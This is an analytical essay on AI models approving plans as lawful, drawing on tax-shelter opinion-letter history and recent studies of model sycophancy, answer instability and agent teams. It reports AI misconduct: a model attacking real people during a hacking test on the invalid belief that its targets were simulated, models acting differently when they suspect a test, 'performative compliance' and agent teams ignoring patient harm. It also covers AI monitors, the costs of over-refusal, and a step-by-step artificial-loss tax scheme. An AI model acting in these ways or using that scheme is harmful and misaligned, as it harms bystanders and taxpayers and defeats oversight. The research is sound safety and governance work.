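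A good judge should respond to good arguments, so a high score isn't necessarily a fault. It is hard to tell whether the models were responding to good arguments. Advocates given the arguments that real lawyers had used in the case won between 51 and 68 percent of trials against the same model without that help, which suggests that legal content mattered somewhat. But the four Qwen judges also favoured whichever side made more separate points. Two law graduates compared the arguments, but they agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their judgments were a weak standard.

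A model that is hard to persuade can be a worse judge than one that is easier to persuade. GPT-5 nano, with its reasoning set to minimal, was the hardest to persuade. But when Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties and their arguments, its decision changed in 58 percent of trials, which is no better than tossing a coin. The larger commercial models changed their decisions in 11 to 18 percent of trials, which is still a lot because the order has no legal significance.

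The problem largely disappeared in the Claude models when there were two advocates, because there was no single user position to agree with. The writer of an opinion letter normally has no opposing advocate.

### False sources that look official

A model may also reach a bad conclusion because it relies on misleading documents. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one European Union law affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. Models answered them with no documents, with the real laws, and with versions in which details such as dates or exceptions had been changed to point to a wrong answer without stating it. The researchers told the models they could disregard documents that seemed misleading.

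| Model | No documents | Genuine documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7% | 79.8% | 17.7% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4% | 87.3% | 19.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25 percent. Every model except Llama scored below that when given altered documents. Gemini answered 70.5 percent correctly from memory but 14 percent with the altered documents, so it must have switched from a correct answer to a wrong one on at least 56 percent of the questions.

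Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models are worse at resisting false authority, but the table only partly supports this. GPT-OSS 120B did worse than the much smaller Qwen-3 8B, but about the same as GPT-OSS 20B, and Qwen-3 8B did slightly better than Qwen-3 4B. Llama resisted best, but it also gained least from the genuine documents, so it may have relied less on the documents it was given. A careful lawyer with a doctored regulation and no way to look up the original might also reach the wrong answer.

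The researchers also argue that this weakness is greater in law than in medicine. That holds for the three largest models, but the four smaller ones did worse with misleading medical texts than with misleading legal ones. All of these models are now well behind the best.

### Records of past approvals

Law firms reuse their earlier letters, and a company that uses a model to approve requests may show it similar past decisions. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when those decisions are wrong. They wrote requests under nine real policies, including Airbnb's refund rules and the IRS's rules for penalty relief, and kept 65 that the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judged to be close calls. They showed each model they tested a request alongside three near-copies of it, each with a recorded decision.

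One guest wanted a refund because the hot water in a rental ran out after ten minutes. The policy covered advertised amenities that didn't work but excluded minor inconveniences. DeepSeek approved the refund in three of six runs when it saw no past cases. The researchers then showed it three past requests that clearly deserved denial, such as one from guests who had left the tap running for an hour. DeepSeek never approved the refund when those requests were labeled "deny" and always approved it when the same requests were labeled "approve".

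This table shows how many percentage points the approval rate rose when the researchers changed the three recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve". In the right-hand column, the past cases differed from the request only on the rule that made the request a close call.

| Model | First set of past cases | Cases differing only on the close rule |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | +51.9 |
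| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | +31.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | +23.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 | −3.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | +36.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 | +2.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 | −7.9 |

The figures for Opus and Terra, and the smaller figure for Sol, are too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers chose requests that were close calls for DeepSeek, which may exaggerate how easily it is swayed compared with the other models.

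Warnings reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Telling DeepSeek that the records might be wrong and that it should decide by the written criteria cut the effect from 39 points to 22. Telling it not to rely on past decisions at all cut the effect to 29.

In Yao's study, the largest Claude and GPT models did best, the opposite of what Molfetta and colleagues found about size. The difference in tasks could explain this. Yao's models had the policy and the facts, so a capable model could detect that a past approval was wrong, while Molfetta's models could check an altered law only against their memory.

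The facts of the past cases still influenced the largest models. When the researchers removed the recorded decisions, all six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests after seeing cases that clearly deserved approval than after seeing cases that clearly didn't, by 13 to 41 points. For example, a guest who gets only ten minutes of hot water seems to have a minor problem compared with a guest who has no running water. Someone who wanted an approval could therefore make it more likely by showing the model only hopeless cases, without falsifying anything.

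### Different answers to the same question

Models can also give different answers to the same question. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) summarised 500 federal appeals on which the judges had split two to one. They asked each of three models 20 times who should win each case, using settings meant to make the answers as repeatable as possible. They called a model unstable on a question if it didn't name the same party all 20 times.

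When asked the same question repeatedly, Claude 3.5 gave contradictory answers to 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o to 43 percent and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4 percent. OpenAI's o1, which spends longer reasoning, did so on 14 of the 50 questions it was given, though the researchers couldn't configure it to be as repeatable as the other models. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them. The models had weighed the arguments differently from one run to the next, as two competent lawyers might.

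Newer models have replaced all four, and there is no exact replication on current ones. Suttle and Lillis repeated their 15 cases without any arguments, and the models gave their most common answer in 71 to 97 percent of trials. These rates aren't comparable with Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's results, which count a question as unstable if any of 20 answers differs. By that measure, a model that gives its usual answer 97 percent of the time on every question would be unstable on about 46 percent of questions, because its chance of giving that answer 20 times in a row is 0.97²⁰, or about 54 percent. The unstable share would be much lower if the variation were concentrated on a few questions.

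Rewording a question can also change the answer. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) varied questions about what ordinary words mean in 138 insurance scenarios and found the models too unreliable to use for legal interpretation without caution.

Because a model's answers to the same legal question can vary, a user can shop for opinions with a single model by asking several times and keeping the answer they like.

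Asking several models may produce less varied answers than asking several people. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. Where the marking rules left room for judgement, two examiners shared one reading and the third took another. Twenty-two of the models adopted the majority reading or one close to it.

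### Advocacy that the user asked for

A one-sided memo is not a sign of bias if the user wanted one. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) tested advocacy and advice separately on 220 contested questions in areas such as public policy and software design. They first made each of six models pick a side. Then, in new conversations, they asked each model either to argue for a given side or to help a user who leaned one way think the question through.

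When asked to argue a side, all six models did so almost fully, averaging 3.87 on a scale where 4 means following the request completely. Their arguments showed almost no sign of which side they had picked themselves.

The models differed much more when they gave advice. On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral 14B and Qwen3.8-27B mostly followed the user's view, and Grok 4.6 tended to push its own. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88 percent of their replies. So a test of whether a model can argue both sides fairly is a poor guide to how it will respond to someone who wants advice.

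The researchers also searched the open models' internal activity for signs of the side each had picked. Ministral's answers followed the user's politics almost perfectly, yet the researchers could still identify its own choice with 88 percent accuracy, against a baseline of 53 percent. The law students in moot courts, by contrast, came to believe in the side they had argued. Ministral looks more like a lawyer who keeps his own opinion to himself, although a signal that researchers can read isn't necessarily a belief.

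None of these were legal questions, and none had a right answer. If a question does have a right answer, giving the one the user leans toward would clearly be sycophantic.

### Experiments in which models kept to the law

Some results are much more favourable to the models. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) repeated experiments first run on human judges, using cases designed to have a legally correct answer. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law in every decision, GPT-4o did so in 90 percent, and Llama 4 Scout in only 50 percent. Scout was the only one of the seven models tested that did worse than the judges. None of the seven favoured a party because it was more sympathetic.

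*Judge AI* (2026) reports a more mixed result from a similar exercise. Half of the models that could read the full case materials showed a sympathy effect. In both studies, the model acted as a judge, and no user pressed it for a particular answer. The studies are good evidence that recent models can apply a clear rule, but they don't test what happens when the person asking has a stake in the result.

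In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) looked for a bias closer to a lawyer's. They used ten models to rerun four experiments on how political loyalties affect people's opinions. The models' answers didn't follow the human pattern, and no model's results correlated strongly and positively with the human results in any of the four experiments.

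That result is evidence against assuming that models reason like partisans, but it has little bearing on legal opinions because the models had no party or client to please. The original experimenters had, for example, reminded people of their party so that they would want to agree with it. The researchers also had to drop 18 of the 40 comparisons because the models left too many questions unanswered, and most of the ten models were small or old.

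### Judging and inventing tax strategies

In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) ran the experiment closest to the shelter opinions. They reconstructed 36 real tax-minimisation strategies, 29 of them from the IRS's list of abusive transactions. They gave four models the relevant law, the facts and the steps, and asked whether each strategy was correct, or at least viable, a lower standard that roughly matches "reasonable basis". They then changed one step in each strategy to make the strategy definitely fail, and asked again.

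| Model | Working strategies called viable | Broken strategies called viable | Broken strategies called correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 35 of 36 | 12 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Claude 4 | 35 of 36 | 20 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 34 of 36 | 14 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 | 11 of 36 |

The zeros are less impressive than they look because the researchers had rewritten the broken strategies until o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 all rejected them as incorrect. With earlier drafts, the models kept making "entirely unwarranted factual assumptions" that would make the strategies work, much as KPMG had written extra representations into its letters.

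Claude 4 accepted more than half of the broken strategies, none of which an expert would have called viable. The researchers call this agreement bias. It may not be sycophancy in the usual sense, since nobody in the prompt said they wanted the plan to work. But the question's wording encouraged a yes, because it began by conceding that the plan might not be correct. A client can likewise encourage a lawyer to say yes by asking for a lower level of opinion.

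The researchers also had two older models devise strategies from scratch, given only the law, the background facts and a goal. A tax expert gave full marks to 11 of o1-preview's 36 attempts and 7 of Claude 3.5's. One of o1-preview's was apparently new, since the researchers searched thoroughly and found no earlier description of it. It works roughly like this, with invented figures:

1. A taxpayer owns 90 percent of a common trust fund, a type of pooled investment. The fund takes two offsetting positions, and one gains $10 million while the other loses $10 million.
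2. The fund closes the losing position, and the taxpayer gets $9 million of the loss.
3. The other investors put in more money, which cuts his share to 10 percent.
4. Later in the same tax year, the fund closes the winning position, and he gets $1 million of the gain.

He reports a net loss of $8 million, although the two positions cancelled each other out. Closing both in the same year avoids the limits Congress placed on such paired trades. The other investors end up with most of the taxable gain, so the plan would work best if they paid little or no US tax, like the foreign partner in the early shelter GAO described. To get full marks, a plan had to work under the laws in the prompt and fit basic commercial reality. A court might still find that this one lacked economic substance.

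Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, relied much less on the language model. They translated a small set of tax laws into formal rules and had a search program try different company structures. They used the language model only to turn a user's plain English into those rules. The program rediscovered part of a well-known scheme for moving profits through Ireland and the Netherlands, and identified the two Dutch provisions that made it profitable. It found nothing new, but each step in its plans cited a particular law that a person could check.

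Models have improved a great deal since o1-preview devised its 11 successful strategies, so current ones could probably do better. Judging the strategies was a separate weakness. When Blair-Stanek and colleagues had models grade them, Claude 4 never gave the lowest mark and graded half of them more generously than the expert did.

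## What the cases predict for AI agents that approve plans as lawful

By late 2026, AI systems do much of the work behind some legal advice, though a lawyer still has to take responsibility for it. *Who supervises the system?* (Meyers and Adler, 2026) describes products that take in a matter, research it, draft motions and choose their own next steps. In a LexisNexis UK survey reported in LawFuel's *Legal AI* (2026), 15 percent of lawyers at large commercial firms said they depended completely on AI to do their work. LexisNexis sells legal AI, so it has an interest in a high figure.

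American professional rules require lawyers to supervise the non-lawyers who help them, and in 2012 the American Bar Association extended its model rule to cover technology. Meyers and Adler, who both work for a large law firm, think the rules suit a person or a single tool better than a system that makes a chain of decisions before a lawyer sees anything. Legal Futures' *AI in law firms* (2026) finds that firms still do much of their everyday supervision as they did before AI. A partner who reads a finished memo can check its reasoning, but can't easily tell which documents the system ignored or how many drafts it discarded.

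Clients have a reason to want a human to sign the opinion, because US tax penalty rules define advice as the analysis or conclusion of a person other than the taxpayer. A client who relies on a model alone may get no protection from penalties.

Outside law firms, sometimes no person signs off on what AI agents do. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a start-up founder whose agents research the market, design a prototype and write a pitch to investors without human oversight. Kolt, a law professor, asks whether the agent that wrote the glowing forecasts committed fraudulent misrepresentation. Models also approve other models' actions. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) says it is typical for one leading model to review another's actions and block harmful steps. These monitors check for harm more than illegality, but a company could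 use the same arrangement for legal sign-off.

### Training in place of fees

A model earns no fee, but it may be sycophantic, and its vendor needs customers. A company choosing between two compliance systems may prefer the one that approves more of its plans. The vendor could then win business by being lenient, much as the Gujarat auditors could. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens, so it is only a prediction from the human cases.

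If AI agents do become biased toward approving plans, the bias would spread differently than it did among tax lawyers. Daugerdas looked for clients who wanted artificial losses, and other tax lawyers could avoid that business. A slight bias in a popular model would favour every user, including those who only wanted an honest answer. But a buyer could detect the bias by running a thousand test cases through the model before signing a contract, which no client could have done with Jenkens.

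Desai and Riedl argue in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) that computer scientists have neglected two duties that human agents owe, loyalty and avoiding conflicts of interest, and should include them in training. This would help only if the developer also specified whom the agent must be loyal to. Batson thought some of Enron's lawyers had gone wrong by treating its officers, rather than the company, as the client. An AI agent that was perfectly loyal to a trader could similarly serve the trader at the expense of the trader's bank.

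### Asking again

AI models have nearly eliminated the cost and delay that once limited opinion shopping. Brown & Wood charged at least $50,000 for a letter, while asking a model the same question again costs almost nothing. In a few minutes a user can reword the question, leave out an unfavorable fact or switch to another model.

Opinion shopping could also happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a company tells one agent to arrange a loan and requires it to get a second agent's approval. When the second refuses, the first revises the plan and resubmits it until the second approves. Some revisions will fix the legal problem, and others will only describe it more favourably. Someone who sees only the final approval can't tell which kind of revision led to it.

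Copies of one model share many of their errors, so a user may gain little by asking fifty times about a plan the model reliably refuses. But if the model reliably approves a bad plan, every customer who asks about it will get the same wrong answer. Jenkens took several years to reach about 1,400 investors, and a widely used model could reach that many in a day. Kolt worries more generally that AI agents could make legal doctrine centralised and brittle. However, once someone finds a shared error, the vendor can correct it for everybody at once.

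### Facts taken from the prompt

A model that answers a legal question usually starts from the facts in the user's prompt. KPMG had to get its clients to sign their factual representations, but a user can tell a model that the buyer and the short seller are not sharing the profit without signing anything. The model may never receive the evidence that they are sharing it.

An agent can also supply a convenient fact itself. Legal Futures' *Legal agentic AI and the problem of rule-bending or breaking* (2026) raises the question of whether rogue behaviour by general-purpose models has lessons for legal practice. An incident at AISI in July 2026 suggests that it does. During a test of hacking skills, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test.

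Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then ran simulated versions of the test. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5.

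This was a hacking test, so it is weak evidence of how often a model would make the same error in a legal memo. But the error resembles that of a lawyer who assumes a fact because the deal depends on it. The direct questions also suggest, as a precaution, asking a model about the facts separately, before telling it which answer would allow the plan to go ahead.

Agents also have an advantage in checking facts. A lawyer accepts many facts on trust because checking them is slow and expensive. An agent with access to a company's contracts, ledgers and emails could compare a trader's claims with all of them, if someone has told it to.

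### Teams of agents

The prospects for BLIPS improved after KPMG divided the legal issues among individuals. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that dividing work among AI agents can have a similar effect. They compared one Claude model with a team of nine copies of it, a project manager and eight coders. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

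No program could both catch 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 percent of them meant treating at least 27, at an average cost of $1,445. A program that kept to $1,000 could treat only 14 patients and would miss at least half the cases.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the programs the model built alone. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A team that behaves well on one task may therefore behave badly on another.

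Agents in the sepsis teams tended to stay within their assigned parts. They were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it harmed patients, or to try to fix it when they did notice. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for these three behaviours, the average gap fell from 24 points to 4. They call this diffusion of responsibility, psychologists' term for when each bystander leaves it to someone else to help.

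The explanation is plausible, but the statistics don't prove it. The researchers did not assign the behaviours at random, and the model that labelled the transcripts had access to the outcome of each run. In the news task, the same behaviours explained the gap much less well.

Having agents review each other's work did not close the sepsis gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility also failed, as did requiring coders to report concerns to the manager, which resembles the SEC's reporting rule for company lawyers. The most reliable remedy was to name one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program, and have the manager write a safety document for the whole team.

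A third task, writing consulting proposals, was closer to legal sign-off, since some clients wanted help with things like getting around sanctions. In this task, putting an ethics lead outside the normal chain of delegation raised the ethics scores of Claude Opus 4.1 teams above those of a single agent.

However, appointing a lead won't help if that agent would itself approve an abusive shelter, just as concentrating responsibility in Daugerdas did not help at Jenkens. The researchers aimed to make a team behave as well as one agent working alone. They also tested only Claude models, and none of the tasks required a legal opinion.

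### What a model does not have to lose

Meyers and Adler point out that an AI system has "no license to lose". *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) argues more broadly that the usual ways of controlling human agents (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) might not work on systems that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. Desai and Riedl reply that AI agents are software, so a company doesn't need to discipline them with rewards and penalties. It can limit what they can do and monitor them better than it could monitor people.

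The human cases support both views to some extent. Watson expected to "catch hell" for opposing BLIPS, and a lawyer at Andrews & Kurth who refused to write an opinion would have risked losing a stream of work. A model faces no such pressure. It also has no fear of prison, and that fear was probably one of the stronger reasons the large firms stopped selling artificial losses. But penalties work badly on sincere bias, whereas a developer can retrain a biased model whether or not the bias is in any sense deliberate.

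The most useful difference between a model and a lawyer may be that a company can ask the model a question without naming a side, while a lawyer knows who is paying. Murrie and colleagues needed 108 experts to test for bias toward the side that hired them. A bank could ask a model about the same deal in three separate conversations, once on its own behalf, once on the lender's and once without naming a client. If the answers keep changing with the client, at least some of them are biased. The test is imperfect because the plan itself may make it obvious who wants it approved.

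A company can also keep every prompt and answer, whereas investigators had to reconstruct DeLap's phone call to Watson from two conflicting memories. But even a complete record of what a model wrote may not show why it reached its answer, and the invalid justifications in the AISI incident were all in writing.

### Approving a quarter-end transaction

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to approve its trading desk's plans, and American accounting rules are still those of 2008. Three days before the quarter ends, a trader describes a transaction like Repo 105. The bank's London company will transfer $10.5 billion of government bonds to a lender for $10 billion in cash, and buy equivalent bonds back a week later. The trader asks whether the transfer is a sale under English law.

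The agent reads the contract and replies, "Yes. Under English law this is a sale, not a charge. Approved." The answer may well be correct. The bank's accounting software then receives the word "approved" and records a sale, and the bank uses the cash to repay debt. If the bank has $27 billion of equity and $450 billion of net assets, its net leverage falls from 16.7 to 16.3. Lehman's auditor usually treated a change of 0.1 as material.

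A fuller sign-off on the same plan might look like this:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | Under English law, the London company is selling the bonds to the lender. |
| Facts checked | The contract is the standard one. Ownership records show that $3 billion of the bonds arrived from the New York company yesterday. |
| Facts assumed | There is no side agreement. The London company owns the bonds from New York. |
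| Intended use | The desk wants to record a sale in the group's American accounts. |
| Left open | Did the New York company sell its bonds under American law? Do the accounting rules allow the group to record a sale? Will the accounts tell investors about these deals? |
| Approval | The transfer may go ahead. Nobody may record it as a sale until the chief accountant has answered the open questions. |

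Both versions give the same answer about English law. The fuller one separates permission to make the transfer from permission to account for it as a sale. It also gives a named person the questions that Lehman's managers failed to connect.

The agent might not know the intended use, since the trader has no need to mention the accounts, but it could ask. Linklaters had seen only a contract, whereas the agent could also look at earlier quarters and see that the desk does much more of this business just before each one ends.

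One weakness of the longer version is that the accounting software could still read "may go ahead" and ignore the rest, as some clients read only the last line of an opinion letter. The bank can guard against this by designing its accounting system to reject any approval that doesn't cover the accounts, which is the kind of software limit Desai and Riedl emphasize.

The other weakness is that a model can easily produce caveats. A list of open questions could become as routine as the disclaimers on tax advisers' emails, unless each question is specific to the deal and somebody has to answer it.

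### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

The safeguards with the best evidence are not letting the person who wants the approval choose the checker, and verifying the facts. The Gujarat experiment supports using them together but doesn't show how well either would work alone. A bank could have its risk department, rather than the trader, choose the model, write the question and collect the documents. Staff could check the facts behind a random fifth of approvals by looking at bank records or calling the other party. Having a second model repeat the legal analysis would be cheaper but less useful, because it might make the same mistake.

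Logging every request and refusal would let an auditor see that an approval came on the eleventh attempt, and what had changed since the tenth. The idea is plausible, but no experiment has tested it. People who expect disclosure may also move their conversations elsewhere, as British barristers warned about the proposals on privilege. A trader could rehearse the request on a private chatbot and submit only the version that worked. Rehearsal would help him much less if the risk department wrote the question.

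The evidence for preserving dissent is mixed. Rosenthal's objections survived in KPMG's files and helped investigators years later, but they didn't stop the sale of BLIPS. In a team of agents, an objection could be lost when a coordinator summarises several reviews in a paragraph. A company could require that the original objection stay attached to the approval and that a named person explain in writing why it was wrong, which nobody at KPMG had to do.

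Telling a model to be neutral is the weakest safeguard, judging by Spamann's reminder to law students and the warnings Yao and colleagues gave DeepSeek.

### Agents designed to obey the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents and require developers to design agents that refuse to break the law, even when their principals order them to. They call agents without this constraint "AI henchmen". They focus mainly on government and other high-stakes uses, and on core parts of constitutional and criminal law, and are unsure how far to regulate private companies' agents in advance.

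An agent that approves its own plans as lawful has to give itself a legal opinion before it acts, so the problems of opinion letters arise within the agent too. O'Keefe and colleagues recognise this, and write that people will need some way to tell whether an agent is making a good-faith effort to follow a reasonable interpretation of the law or merely offering a rationalisation.

One option is for the agent to predict what a court would decide. The prediction would have to ignore the possibility of bribing a judge or hiding evidence, which might change the result without making the conduct legal. American tax advisers similarly have to ignore the odds of an audit. The method works badly for questions that courts rarely hear, such as those about the many rules that bind the executive branch. True-sale opinions have a similar problem because a court usually tests one only if the seller goes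 bankrupt.

They also leave open how confident the agent must be. If an agent goes ahead with every plan that it thinks has a 51 percent chance of being lawful, and its estimates are accurate, about 49 of every 100 such plans will break the law. Lawyers and clients in the shelter market fought over this threshold. A higher threshold seems sensible for serious crimes, but it would be excessive for an ordinary tax position that the law lets people take if they disclose it.

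Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, thinks the proposal is legally workable but sees no technical reason why a model should be easier to train to follow the law than to follow human values. She warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law under evaluation and behaves differently once oversight weakens. She also argues that an agent trained on the letter of the law may find a plan that satisfies the wording but defeats its purpose, while one that follows the law's spirit needs the moral and social judgement that the proposal was meant to avoid.

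The shelters are good examples of plans that satisfied the words of the tax code but defeated its purpose. They also suggest a partial answer to her, because the economic substance doctrine is itself part of the law. A model can learn how courts have applied it from decades of judgments, without inventing a purpose for the tax code. It would still face hard cases, including some on which judges disagreed.

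O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report other criticisms from a meeting of more than forty scholars. Some feared that imposing duties on the agent would draw attention away from its developer. The Maple bankers similarly blamed Freshfields, and a manager could as easily blame an AI system that he had chosen and prompted himself. The scholars also noted that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules, and that developers would have to decide how literally an agent should read a statute.

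In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) treat obedience to the law as necessary but not sufficient for safe AI. They also ask whether developers could game tests of that obedience.

### The cost of refusing too often

An agent that refused every plan would never approve an unlawful one, but nobody would use it. Suppose a company submits 10,000 plans a year, 100 of them unlawful, to an agent that blocks 90 percent of the unlawful plans and mistakenly blocks 5 percent of the lawful ones. The agent would block 90 unlawful plans and 495 lawful ones, so about 85 percent of its refusals would be wrong.

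If a lawyer spends two hours on each refusal, the company pays for 1,170 hours of work, or 13 hours for every unlawful plan stopped. That is a lot to pay if most of the plans are minor breaches of a reporting rule, but little if one is another BLIPS. Staff who know that most refusals are mistaken may also start overriding them without reading the reasons.

The workshop proceedings describe a similar trade-off. An agent that consulted a human lawyer about every legal question would lose much of its efficiency, and an autonomous weapon that wrongly refused to attack a lawful target could endanger the soldiers relying on it. But in many cases an agent can give an answer between approval and refusal. Tax lawyers already give opinions at several levels of confidence, and an agent could reply that a position has about a 40 percent chance of being upheld and that the client should disclose it on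 the return.

### Models that suspect a test

A company would want to test any such agent before relying on it, for example by including a few plans the company knows are unlawful, but current models often suspect they are being tested. In the AISI technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected.

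A model can suspect a test without behaving differently, but Anthropic found signs in 43 percent of its audit transcripts that Mythos 5.2 was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gave little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction. A model might be stricter when it suspects a test, in which case its refusals in tests would overstate how careful it is at work. It might also take more risks, as Mythos 5 apparently did when it reasoned that its targets weren't real.

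The Gujarat researchers had an easier task, because they re-checked real factory readings. A company could similarly investigate the facts behind a random sample of the approvals its agent has already given. Because those approvals were part of the agent's ordinary work, there would have been no artificial test case for it to recognise. Such a check can establish facts such as whether the London company owned the bonds, but not whether a court would uphold a disputed tax position.
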